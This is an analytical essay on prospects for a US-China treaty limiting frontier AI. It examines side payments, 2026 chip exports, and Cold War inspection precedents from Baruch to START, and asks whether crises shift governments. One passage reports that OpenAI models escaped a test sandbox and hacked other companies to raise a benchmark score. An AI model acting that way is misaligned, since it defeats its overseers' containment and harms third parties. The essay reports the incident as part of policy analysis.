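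The MIRI agreement is meant to leave a country with nothing to gain from withdrawing. Under its terms, a country that withdraws has 12 months to help neutralise its chip clusters and other assets useful for developing superintelligence, and the other parties may still act against it later if it races to do so. This might restrain a medium-sized country, but it is hard to imagine the United States dismantling its data centres because it had decided to leave a treaty.

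A deal could instead include rules for sharing future gains. Plan A leaves most disputes to bargaining, and in one scene Xi and the American president yell at each other before agreeing to ban a training method. The critic suspects that Plan A lacks a procedure because any rule that suited one power would tend not to suit the other. If bargaining strength decides each dispute, a power that expects to become weaker should want its rights written down before it signs.

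### What could each side offer?

In the worked example, an equal split requires a side payment from China to America, although most discussion of side payments is about what America could give China. An equal split under Plan A would probably also require a payment from China. Plan A already gives China time and algorithms, so adding chips would make Washington's problem worse. A payment to China makes more sense under the MIRI agreement, which would keep China in second place.

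China could offer the United States rare earths, whose supply it dominates, and the transformers and other power equipment it makes, which American data centres need. It could also accept a lower ceiling than the United States for some years, or more inspections, although it would find such visible inequality humiliating.

| Payment | Who bears the cost | Can the payer stop or reverse it? | Effect on the ceiling |
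|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips for China | The United States, in lost advantage, while chip companies profit | Future deliveries only | China could train more if it left |
| Remote use of supervised data centres | The country that provides them | Yes, almost immediately | Small, if inspectors can check the work |
| Chipmaking equipment for China | The United States and its allies | Partly, by withholding parts and servicing | Large: China could make more chips for itself |
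| Access to finished models | AI companies | Yes, if they keep the weights | Small, though users could train models on the outputs |
| Published research | AI companies | No | Large: each permitted FLOP achieves more |
| Lower tariffs | Competing industries and the treasury | Yes | None |
| Money | Taxpayers | Future instalments only | None directly |
| Rare earths or power equipment for America | China | Future deliveries only | Small: data centres become easier to build |

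If the two powers together need 84 to accept a treaty that yields 80, a payment from one to the other won't close the gap, because it leaves the total unchanged. The total rises if one side gives the other something the recipient values more than the giver does. For example, if America gives up chips worth 2 to it and 6 to China, the total becomes 84. Lower tariffs on both sides could also raise the total by making both countries richer. But the two countries could lower tariffs without an AI treaty, so this is an inducement only if each would really keep them high otherwise.

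The people who give something up in a side payment are often not the ones who benefit. If the US government offered China American research, OpenAI and Anthropic would lose their most valuable secrets, while the government took credit for the treaty. Paying China in cash would be more honest, but Congress would have to approve it, and few members would want to defend the payment.

Other countries would also expect something in return. Friedman lists Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands among those with interests and leverage of their own. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that etch the most advanced chips, so the Netherlands could demand a lot for cooperating. MIRI proposes offering member countries access to monitored computing clusters, with technical help and cost-sharing for poorer members. Countries that stay out would face trade restrictions, including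 bans on importing their AI services. The benefits of joining would suit Brazil or Kenya much better than the United States and China, which would be paying for them.

### Did chips tempt Beijing in 2026?

Washington has already tried selling China better chips. It eased its licensing policy for Nvidia's H200 in January 2026, and Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports that it approved exports of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026. Companies had asked to ship 3.4 million. If each approved chip counts as one H100-equivalent, which probably overstates some of them, the approvals equaled about 44 percent of China's stock at the end of 2025 but only 2 percent of the world's stock in July.

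In theory this is close to an ideal side payment, since America gives up a small share of its advantage and China gains a lot, but China did not take most of it. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the records are marked "Approved, not shipped", so they don't prove that any chips arrived. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That would be roughly 77,000 chips at about $31,000 each, the price implied by MIRI's figure of $500,000 for 16. In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them. By then Beijing had restricted imports, and about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong.

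Chinese companies want these chips more than their government does. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud provider who called the effect of American chips on the country's AI "huge, really huge". But the government would be the one signing the treaty, and it seems to care more about self-reliance. So Alibaba's demand for chips is a poor guide to what Beijing would give up for them.

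Beijing may want an end to the controls themselves, which would be a much bigger concession. *MAD problem*, citing people familiar with the 2024 talks in Geneva, reports that Chinese officials refused to discuss AI safety until America lifted its controls on advanced chips. If China could also buy the best chipmaking equipment, it would no longer need Washington's permission. But once Chinese factories could make such chips in large numbers, America would lose its leverage for good, and inspectors would have a second big supply chain to watch. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that American and allied control over chips and the tools to make them has a half-life of five to ten years. If so, relief from the controls would be worth noticeably less to Beijing by the early 2030s.

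Washington never asked for a development ceiling in return for the H200 sales, so they were not a fair test of whether China would accept one in exchange for chips. It attached security conditions and a 25 percent tariff, charged when the chips passed through the United States on their way to China. It did not ask for inspections, as a treaty drafter would have. Having already offered these chips for money, Washington would find it harder to offer them again in return for something far more demanding.

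It would also have to convince China that the supply would last. The November rule on overseas data centres came only ten months after Washington eased the H200 rules. Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the new rule requires companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil to apply for licences to buy advanced chips. American politics could easily lead to further cuts. The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the H200 approvals, and all four Chinese buyers it highlighted, including Alibaba and Tencent, are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged military backing.

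Paying in chips would also strengthen China for a race if the treaty failed. At 40 percent utilization, 879,000 H100-equivalents could reach the MIRI agreement's main training limit in about 47 minutes. Inspectors could prevent this while the chips stayed in monitored buildings, but not if China expelled the inspectors. Renting out supervised computing power is safer because the owner can switch it off, but it is less attractive to a government that dislikes depending on foreigners.

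### The nuclear bargain and the ozone fund

The Non-Proliferation Treaty includes a side payment. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits states that can help to do so. Wasil and colleagues note that the IAEA supports peaceful nuclear work, and the organisation that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention supports peaceful chemistry, partly to encourage states to join.

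Dodge and Hochberg see a warning in the history of such help. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, under which countries would share nuclear materials and expertise for civilian use, but some of the technology and trained people ended up in weapons programmes. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Chips given as payment carry an even greater risk of misuse, because a company can use the same data centre to answer customers' questions or train a forbidden model, whereas a country with a power reactor still has to extract plutonium and build a bomb.

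The nuclear bargain also offered help with nuclear technology to countries that lacked it. China already has a large AI industry, so American help would be worth less to it than a reactor was to a country without one. China also joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as one of the five states that could keep their bombs. In an AI treaty that froze the American lead, it would be in the position of the states that agreed not to build them.

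Side payments worked better under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer by limiting chemicals such as CFCs, then used in refrigerators and aerosols. China and India stayed out at first because substitutes were expensive. In 1990 richer countries agreed to pay developing countries' extra costs of switching through a fund that started with $160 million for three years, plus $80 million if China and India joined. Both soon did. The protocol also restricted trade in these chemicals with non-members, which made staying out less attractive.

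Several features of that fund would suit an AI treaty. It covered specific costs, such as converting a factory, and later agreements released money in instalments as countries showed that they had cut production. Rich and poor countries had equal numbers of seats on its governing committee. An AI fund could pay for monitoring equipment, new data centre space and compensation for owners whose chips had to move, none of which would help anyone train a better model.

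Payment did not prevent cheating. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, and a year later they traced much of it to the Chinese provinces of Shandong and Hebei. China cracked down and emissions fell again. Outsiders could detect these emissions by measuring the air in South Korea, but a secret training run doesn't release a gas they could trace.

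The bigger difference is what the parties gave up. Substitutes for CFCs kept food just as cold, and no country lost military power by using them. The $240 million is less than 0.04 percent of what the biggest American technology companies are spending on computing clusters this year. A fund could cover the practical costs of an AI treaty fairly cheaply, but nobody knows what sum would compensate a great power for giving up the chance to dominate the next century, or whether it would accept any sum.

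The ability to stop paying protects the payer but makes the offer less attractive. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits and inspections in return for sanctions relief. Wasil and colleagues recount how the United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed sanctions while Iran was still complying. Iran kept complying for a time, then gradually stopped. China would remember this if Washington offered tariff relief that the next president could cancel.

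China would be especially wary of giving up something permanent, such as the information inspectors gather, for something temporary. Friedman's advice to begin with reversible concessions makes more sense if both sides follow it. For instance, China could allow a few inspections each month in return for a month's use of supervised chips. Either side could stop without losing much, and both could delay permanent concessions, such as publishing research, until the arrangement had survived a change of president.

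## Have rival powers accepted intrusive inspection before?

Rival powers have accepted intrusive inspection before, though usually long after one of them first asked for it. For most of the forty years after 1946, the Soviet Union refused to let American inspectors onto its territory. In September 1986, eighteen months after Mikhail Gorbachev took power, it agreed to inspections of its army, and by the summer of 1988 American teams were counting its nuclear missiles. Soviet leaders had worried about spies, exposing military weakness and being permanently held in second place. Critics expect Beijing to have similar worries about an AI treaty.

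### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. A committee led by David Lilienthal and Dean Acheson of the State Department concluded that inspectors alone could not stop other countries from building them. It proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous nuclear activity itself. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the authority would have spread its plants across several countries, so that no country would gain a great advantage if the scheme broke down. Plan A's data centres in Canada and Mongolia serve a similar purpose.

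Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal to the United Nations that June, made it harsher. Violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and no country could use its Security Council veto to protect them. The first step would be a survey of Soviet resources. Washington would give up its bombs only in later stages, so it could abandon the process early and lose little, while Moscow could not take back what the survey had revealed.

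Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded five days later with roughly the reverse. Under his proposal, every country would destroy its atomic weapons within three months, each state would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *International Control*, the Soviet Union abstained when the UN's atomic energy commission voted on Baruch's proposal on 31 December, and the plan had failed by early 1947. Ten members voted for it and none against, but the Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council.

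Moscow publicly endorsed inspection in 1946. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's files, describes how Soviet officials worried that they looked weak because their proposals left out international control. In November 1946 Stalin approved adding permanent control by special inspection bodies. But he had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko later said he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. A power that is behind can therefore endorse inspection in public without intending to accept the ceiling that the inspectors would enforce.

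Zaidi and Dafoe think any of several problems might have been enough to make the plan fail. The two governments distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world, and by mid-1946 the Americans were negotiating mainly for propaganda. As they point out, this is a single case, so the outcome alone proves little. Even so, less than a year after Hiroshima, the US government officially proposed giving up its monopoly on the atomic bomb.

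### Three inspections or seven

By the mid-1950s both countries were testing hydrogen bombs, and public alarm about radioactive fallout was growing. A test ban is a kind of development ceiling, because a country that cannot test warheads will struggle to improve them. Instruments could detect atmospheric tests from far away, but they could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. The U.S. State Department's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* describes how experts from both sides met in Geneva in 1958 and proposed a network of 170 to 180 land stations and ten ships. The experts recognised that inspectors would still have to visit the sites of some tremors.

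The two sides then spent years arguing over how many visits to allow. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, report that American officials at first wanted 20 a year, enough to check a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. They later lowered this to between eight and ten, and then to seven in February 1963, according to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology* (1963). The Soviet Union never offered more than three, and sometimes offered none.

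If 20 visits covered a fifth of the unidentified tremors, there were about 100 such tremors a year. Suppose ten had been secret tests and inspectors had chosen sites at random. Seven visits would have had about a 53 percent chance of reaching at least one test, and three visits about 27 percent. The real chances were probably better, since inspectors would have gone to the most suspicious tremors. American caution also rested partly on new seismic data that turned out to be misleading.

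In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, Nikita Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year, apparently believing that an American negotiator had mentioned two to four. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) replied that the negotiator remembered saying eight to ten.

Khrushchev often said that more than three inspections would amount to spying, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Kennedy offered to accept reasonable security measures on the inspectors' journeys. His science adviser, Wiesner, wrote in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology* that about three-quarters of Soviet earthquakes happened in the Kuril Islands and Kamchatka, two small and remote areas. Inspectors who went mostly there would have seen little of the country. But Khrushchev had another reason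 to keep them out, writing in his memoirs that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew the offer of inspections. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on that day's meeting records that the American and British negotiators saw no point in arguing. They said they would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, without inspectors. The three governments finished the treaty in ten days, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

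The Cuban missile crisis helped produce the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty, but the governments reached agreement by dropping intrusive inspection. Testing moved underground, and Burr and Montford judge that the treaty helped the superpowers keep developing weapons by making underground tests routine. An AI treaty could similarly limit only the training runs that are too big to hide, with no inspectors to look for smaller ones.

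### Stockholm and the missile treaties

Soviet leaders kept refusing inspections for another two decades. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reports that they rejected them under the SALT I agreements of 1972, which limited long-range missiles and missile defences, because they feared espionage. Each side relied on its own satellites instead. A 1976 treaty allowed foreign observers at some large peaceful nuclear explosions, such as those used to dig canals, but it did not enter into force until 1990.

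The breakthrough came in September 1986, when 35 countries in the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe approved the *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986). They promised to give 42 days' notice of army exercises with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, and to invite observers to the larger ones, though hosts could keep observers away from restricted sites. Any country could also demand an inspection on another's territory. The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* reported that Moscow had never before accepted automatic inspection of conventional forces deep inside the Soviet Union.

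No country had to accept more than three of these inspections a year, the same number Khrushchev had once offered. Lars-Erik Lundin, a former Swedish diplomat, writes that so few inspections mattered less for preventing surprise attacks than for establishing the principle of inspection, which armed forces in several countries had strongly resisted.

Hotta (2021), in *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference*, attributes the Soviet decision to Gorbachev, his new foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze, and the diplomat negotiating in Stockholm, who together overcame opposition from the KGB and the military. Hotta finds that the Chernobyl nuclear accident five months earlier was not decisive.

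A month after Stockholm, Gorbachev agreed in principle to intrusive inspection of nuclear missiles, and in December 1987 he and Ronald Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It abolished the two countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors first checked each side's declarations. According to the Federation of American Scientists, in 60 days American teams carried out 114 inspections covering 129 Soviet sites, and Soviet teams carried out 31.

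According to the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five, and 10 a year for the five after that, or 185 in all. Each could also permanently monitor one of the other's missile factories, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. Thirty inspectors lived near each factory and could measure, weigh and sometimes X-ray large objects that came out, but they could not go inside.

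The Soviet Union had declared 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, so Moscow gave up more than twice as many. Both sides ended at zero, which probably helped because it was easy to present as fair. Destroying the missiles also made inspection easier to accept, since a government loses little by revealing the location of a weapon it is about to destroy. By contrast, American inspectors in a Chinese data centre would be looking at machines that China meant to keep.

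START, signed in 1991, is a better precedent because it extended inspection to long-range missiles that both sides kept. Yearly quotas under the INF Treaty, START and its successor New START ranged from 10 to 28 inspections. Hosts escorted the inspectors, controlled their travel and checked their equipment. Inspectors went only to declared sites, and governments relied on satellites and spies to find hidden ones.

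Under START, these two rivals let each other inspect their nuclear missiles, so it seems likely that some great power would eventually let a rival count its AI chips. But the inspectors mostly counted and measured the missiles, and learned very little about how to build better ones. START is therefore a good precedent for chip consolidation but a poor one for a research ban.

Acceptance did not last either. Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

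### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

For its first two decades, the inspection system of the Non-Proliferation Treaty concentrated on nuclear sites that governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had come close to building a bomb at secret sites. Governments responded by giving the IAEA more power. In 1997 the agency approved the Additional Protocol, a template that supplements a state's existing agreement with the agency.

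Under the protocol, states must report on more of their nuclear industry, including factories that make centrifuges. Inspectors can visit on 24 hours' notice and can ask to take samples almost anywhere in the country to look for traces of nuclear material. A state that says it cannot provide access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors another way. More than half of the treaty's members without nuclear weapons have adopted the protocol, but many have not.

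In this case, the failure of weak inspections led to stronger ones in only six years. However, the IAEA already existed, and the states without nuclear weapons had accepted the principle of inspection. The five recognised nuclear powers were mainly strengthening a system that bound other countries more tightly than it bound them. In an AI treaty, the United States and China would be the main countries under inspection.

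### Patterns across the treaties

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) uses a database at Uppsala University to compare 99 provisions for checking compliance in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. It sorts the provisions by whether the inspectors come from the parties themselves, a new organisation created by the treaty, or an existing organisation. Organisations provide the inspectors for 47.4 percent of the provisions in multilateral treaties but only 4.9 percent in bilateral ones, where the parties nearly always inspect each other.

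They also found that organisations use remote monitoring, such as cameras and electronic seals, eight to nine times as often as parties that inspect each other do. They conclude that an AI treaty should rely mainly on continuous monitoring of computing, with visits to investigate anything odd.

The sample behind these percentages is small. They would fit 61 bilateral provisions, of which three used inspectors from an organisation, and 38 multilateral provisions, of which 18 did. The finding about remote monitoring would then depend on about 21 provisions, some from the same treaties. It may also reflect what the treaties limit more than who inspects. Cameras and seals suit the IAEA's work because it monitors nuclear material that may sit in storage for decades, whereas the missile treaties could rely on satellites and occasional counts.

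Under Plan A, the United States and China would inspect each other and continuously monitor each other's data centres, a combination that has rarely been used. The monitoring at Votkinsk is a precedent, but it covered only one factory gate. Satellite monitoring has stronger precedents. All ten clauses in the database that forbid interference with national technical means, which include satellites, and all seven that forbid hiding things from them, come from bilateral treaties. The two countries could copy these clauses almost word for word.

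Baker reviewed how well nuclear verification had worked under treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, American and Soviet arms limits, and test bans. In each group, the strongest widely used system has had no known major failure and has detected every known attempt at a serious violation. Weaker systems missed some attempts, as the IAEA's did in Iraq.

But there have been at most a few such attempts against the strongest systems. If there were three, a system that missed a third of all violations would still have about a 30 percent chance of catching all three, so a perfect record is only modest evidence that the system is good. The Additional Protocol is almost untested, because no state is known to have tried to build or run a secret plant for making nuclear fuel while the protocol applied to it. Inspections also weren't responsible for every detection. In 2014, thirteen years after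 the INF Treaty's inspections had ended, the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile.

Baker's finding that each of the strongest inspection systems followed a weaker one may be more useful to treaty drafters. The IAEA inspected research reactors before it inspected all of a country's nuclear facilities, and the superpowers inspected medium-range missiles before long-range ones. For AI, Baker recommends starting with a limited system whose powers governments could expand quickly, while engineers develop ways to check chips without exposing secrets. Baker thinks that with those preparations, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI hardware would be no worse than those that nuclear treaties overcame.

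### Is AI too general and too commercial?

Some arms control specialists think the nuclear comparison is a mistake. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, published by the London think tank Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) point out that nuclear weapons require special materials that leave measurable traces, whereas AI is general-purpose software that spreads easily. They conclude that IAEA-style inspection would not work for AI, and would rather regulate it the way the United States regulates new medicines.

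AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that chips are too hard to control to play the role that uranium plays in nuclear non-proliferation. People already smuggle them, Chinese companies are learning to make them, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. Controls on AI would also affect many more businesses than nuclear controls do, because companies in almost every industry can use AI, while nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy.

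Miles Brundage argues in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* that chips are much easier to monitor than nuclear technology. The supply of advanced chips depends on one company in Taiwan and one in the Netherlands, whereas nine countries have nuclear weapons. Critics are right that finished models are software anyone can copy, but training a frontier model still takes a large data centre. Their case is stronger for treaties that must last for decades, because by then China may have its own advanced chip industry and a secret project may need far fewer chips.

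Brundage also thinks the thousand largest data centres would be much harder to track than the ten largest, and that a dangerous change to an AI system might take only hours. The IAEA usually inspects nuclear material every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly someone could turn it into a bomb. But 10,000 H100s could reach the MIRI agreement's main training limit in three days, so monthly visits would be nearly useless and inspectors would need to monitor such a site continuously.

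The commercial objection is partly about cost. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a frontier AI company may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. A thousand AI inspectors at $500,000 each would cost more than three times the IAEA's 2022 verification budget of about $150 million, but this is still affordable. Chemical companies also sell valuable products and have accepted inspectors, so commercial interests do not rule out inspection.

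Zaidi and Dafoe mention a difference between nuclear weapons and AI that is harder to answer. Once a country can retaliate after a nuclear attack, additional warheads add little to its security, so it can accept limits on them. AI has no obvious point after which further progress stops being useful. The Soviet Union had also roughly caught up with the United States in nuclear forces by the mid-1970s, before the inspection treaties. An AI treaty would have to limit a technology in which one side is still ahead and both expect large gains from further progress.

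*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) matches 24 of the IAEA's tools to possible AI equivalents. It does not address whether AI is like nuclear technology in general. For each equivalent, it considers how technically complex it would be, whether it would need international cooperation, who would want it, and how soon it could start. Of the three it discusses in detail, a public database of news, research papers and shipping data gets a high feasibility rating because it needs nobody's permission. Voluntary reporting by companies gets a medium rating, and compulsory inventories of data centre hardware get a low one.

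The MIRI agreement and Plan A both begin with something like a hardware inventory, which Krawec rates low because no international body has the power to demand one. A treaty could create such a body, so although the rating is a fair judgment of what researchers could set up now, it is weak evidence about what governments might sign.

### How long did acceptance take?

The dates below run from the first serious demand to an agreed text, which was sometimes years before the text took effect.

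| Term | Demanded | Agreed | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| International ownership of dangerous nuclear activities | 1946 | Never | |
| Inspections to enforce a complete test ban | 1958 | 1996, but still not in force | The Cold War had ended |
| Inspection of long-range missiles | About 1970 | 1991 | New Soviet leaders, and experience with the INF Treaty |
| Wider access to undeclared nuclear sites | 1991 | 1997 | Inspectors had found Iraq's secret programme |

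The Soviet Union refused intrusive inspection for decades and then quickly accepted it. *Verification* (1990), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, called the change after 1985 dramatic, and few people had predicted it. A refusal by Washington or Beijing in 2026 is therefore a fairly good guide to what either would sign in 2027, but a poor guide to what they would sign in 2040. Plan A needs both to agree in 2029. That is possible, since Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty 33 months after taking office, but nobody could have planned for his coming to power when he did.

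Rivals started with limited inspections in all of these cases. Moscow allowed three inspections a year of army exercises before it allowed twenty a year of missile sites. The MIRI agreement and Plan A would skip a limited first stage like Stockholm, on the grounds that there is no time for it. The historical record is discouraging if that is true, but if there is time, the record supports starting now with something small, such as a few reciprocal visits to civilian data centres to count chips.

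The record also makes inspection look easier to negotiate than it is. The Uppsala database contains agreements and Baker mostly reviews signed treaties, so failed negotiations are largely missing. Such a sample would omit the Baruch Plan and count the 1963 test ban as a success, even though its negotiators gave up on inspection. Nobody knows how many other proposals governments abandoned before agreeing on a text. But some of the failures are weak evidence against inspection. Stalin wanted a bomb and the United States wanted to keep its own, so less intrusive inspections would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan.

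## Would a crisis make governments accept what they now refuse?

People who want an AI treaty can concede that the US and Chinese governments would refuse intrusive terms today. They hope that a frightening event could change minds in both governments as quickly as Gorbachev's rise to power changed Soviet policy.

Scher and colleagues want their agreement ready for when world leaders are "mobilized to address the situation". They argue that understanding the risk should be enough to move a government, because even a 10 percent chance of human extinction is far worse than any risk governments tolerate elsewhere. The nuclear industry, for example, takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

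In Plan A, the president makes the offer to China after several "Mythos moments", named after Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that was suddenly much better at hacking than earlier models. Astral Codex Ten cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in crises and is shaped by whoever has a plausible plan ready.

AI Frontiers expects political will to appear quickly if AI causes mass unemployment or helps terrorists build weapons of mass destruction. It suggests that both governments might feel the pressure at once, since a rogue AI would cause turmoil everywhere, whichever country built it.

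### How could a crisis change a government's mind?

A crisis could raise leaders' estimate of the danger. In the worked example of a race between two powers, a deal became possible only when both put the risk of disaster at 20 percent. A scare that raised a president's estimate from 2 percent to 10 might change the president's public statements without producing a treaty. The threshold would be lower for a leader who, like Scher and colleagues, thought extinction much worse than losing the race.

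A crisis could also frighten voters, which would make it safer for politicians to support a treaty, whatever they privately believed. In Plan A, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election. Kokotajlo told the Lawfare podcast that by then AI companies might be spending more on data centres than the United States spends on its armed forces. Public fear would make more difference in America than in China, where leaders fear unrest but don't have to win an election.

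Finally, refusing inspection looks worse after an accident. If a Chinese model broke into American banks, Washington would want to know what else its developer was running, and would assume the worst if Beijing refused to let inspectors in. But suspicion can also lead to a confrontation, as it did with Iraq.

### What did the scares of 2026 change?

This year's AI security incidents are a partial test. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, as OpenAI disclosed on the 21st. The models were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Anthropic disclosed similar incidents. Center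 for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) reports that both companies paused training and largely restarted it after strengthening their safeguards.

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, AI company employees published "Pacing the Frontier", the open letter asking the US government to help with tools to pace AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories included senior executives. The signatories warned that AI companies might be close to automating their own research, that AI could then improve faster than anyone could control, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone.

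The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reprints the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks this let people sign even if they saw no need for a slowdown now. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the letter was "softpedaling", because it treated AI as a good thing that needs some extra care. By one count that evening, the signatories made up 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's, but they included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist.

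The escape probably helped the letter but was not the only cause. In its endorsement, Anthropic cited research on self-improving AI that it had published in June.

Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed Amodei's September call for a global slowdown, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November), proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies and giving the government power to block risky training. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause. But the evaluators resemble on-site inspection, and the power to block training resembles a development ceiling, with American officials in charge. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a "chilly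 reception" outside Anthropic.

Reactions in Washington were just as negative in September. On the 8th, Bessent said, "We can't pause because the Chinese won't pause." Saunders (2026) reports in *AIPolitics 29* that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, told Amodei to "go ahead" and slow down without waiting for anyone's permission. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium and said companies were responsible for making AI safe. In December, Axios reported that Sacks had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

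The administration had also begun to change course on American frontier models in June, before OpenAI disclosed the escape. The Center for American Progress describes a secret system that amounts to licensing. It includes that month's export-control order against Anthropic, which kept Mythos and Fable off the market for weeks, and OpenAI's agreement to a restricted release of GPT-5.6. The timing suggests that officials were reacting more to what the models could do than to any accident.

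| Demand | What had changed by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Federal control over the release of American models | An unofficial licensing system since June |
| Industry support for tools to slow AI | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the July letter |
| A US-China channel for AI incidents | Agreed in September |
| Independent audits of frontier models | An Illinois law requires them from January 2028 |
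| A pause or development ceiling | Bessent and Johnson rejected a pause |
| Chips under joint monitoring | Nothing; Washington tightened its chip controls in November |
| Foreign inspectors in data centres | Neither government has offered to admit any |

None of these changes would let either country inspect or restrain the other's AI industry. Defenders of the crisis theory can fairly reply that a few hacks were too small a shock, but the year's events were only modestly encouraging for them. After the letter came out, Kokotajlo raised his estimate of the chance of Plan A from 15 to 18 percent and cut his estimate for a race at full speed from 30 to 20 percent. Most of the 10 points he took from the race therefore went to outcomes other than Plan A.

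### Does public alarm lead to a treaty?

An AP-NORC poll found that 64 percent of Americans already think AI is developing too fast. That doesn't mean they would accept Chinese inspectors in the United States, and the question doesn't measure how much the issue affects their votes. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that AI did not seem to decide votes in the midterm elections outside some local races and ballot measures.

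Congress has agreed on little about AI. Members had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described "political intransigence" in response to the industry's warnings. Saunders notes that the AI-related bill due for a House vote that week concerned who pays for electrical equipment. The new Congress wants more regulation, but Londono (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that a bill would have to survive a possible presidential veto.

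Frightened voters might also want something simpler than a treaty. IFP worries that a backlash could produce badly designed policies, such as a broad ban on new data centres. Congress could pass a ban like that without talking to China, so politicians could respond to the fear while leaving the international problem unsolved. *The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom*, a 2025 essay on how AI might slow down, suggests that a coalition of voters who mainly fear for their jobs or their children might object to how companies use AI without objecting to the development of more powerful models.

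Public pressure could still help a treaty indirectly, by producing the domestic rules that Kokotajlo would now like America to adopt before it approaches China. A post from China Central Television, the state broadcaster, also said that Washington must first prove that its rules bind its own companies, and suggested investigations and outside audits. The post was widely read as setting out China's conditions for the September talks. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has already done most of this, but a licensing system that the government keeps secret proves little to China.

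### Could leaders understand the danger and still refuse?

Friedman describes an "awakening" theory of politics, in which leaders will agree once they see the danger. He objects that it treats every disagreement as a lack of information, when Chinese leaders might prefer weaker AI under their own control. The Chinese Communist Party also sees AI as a way to manage social stability and strengthen the state, so learning how powerful AI could become might make it less willing to share control.

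The Center for American Progress makes a good point in reply, that an AI that caused chaos across China would threaten the Party's rule. It thinks Chinese leaders are confident they can control their own companies but fear a model that an American company releases in a hurry. This gives Beijing a selfish reason to want inspectors at American companies but much less reason to admit them to Chinese ones, and reciprocal inspection would require both.

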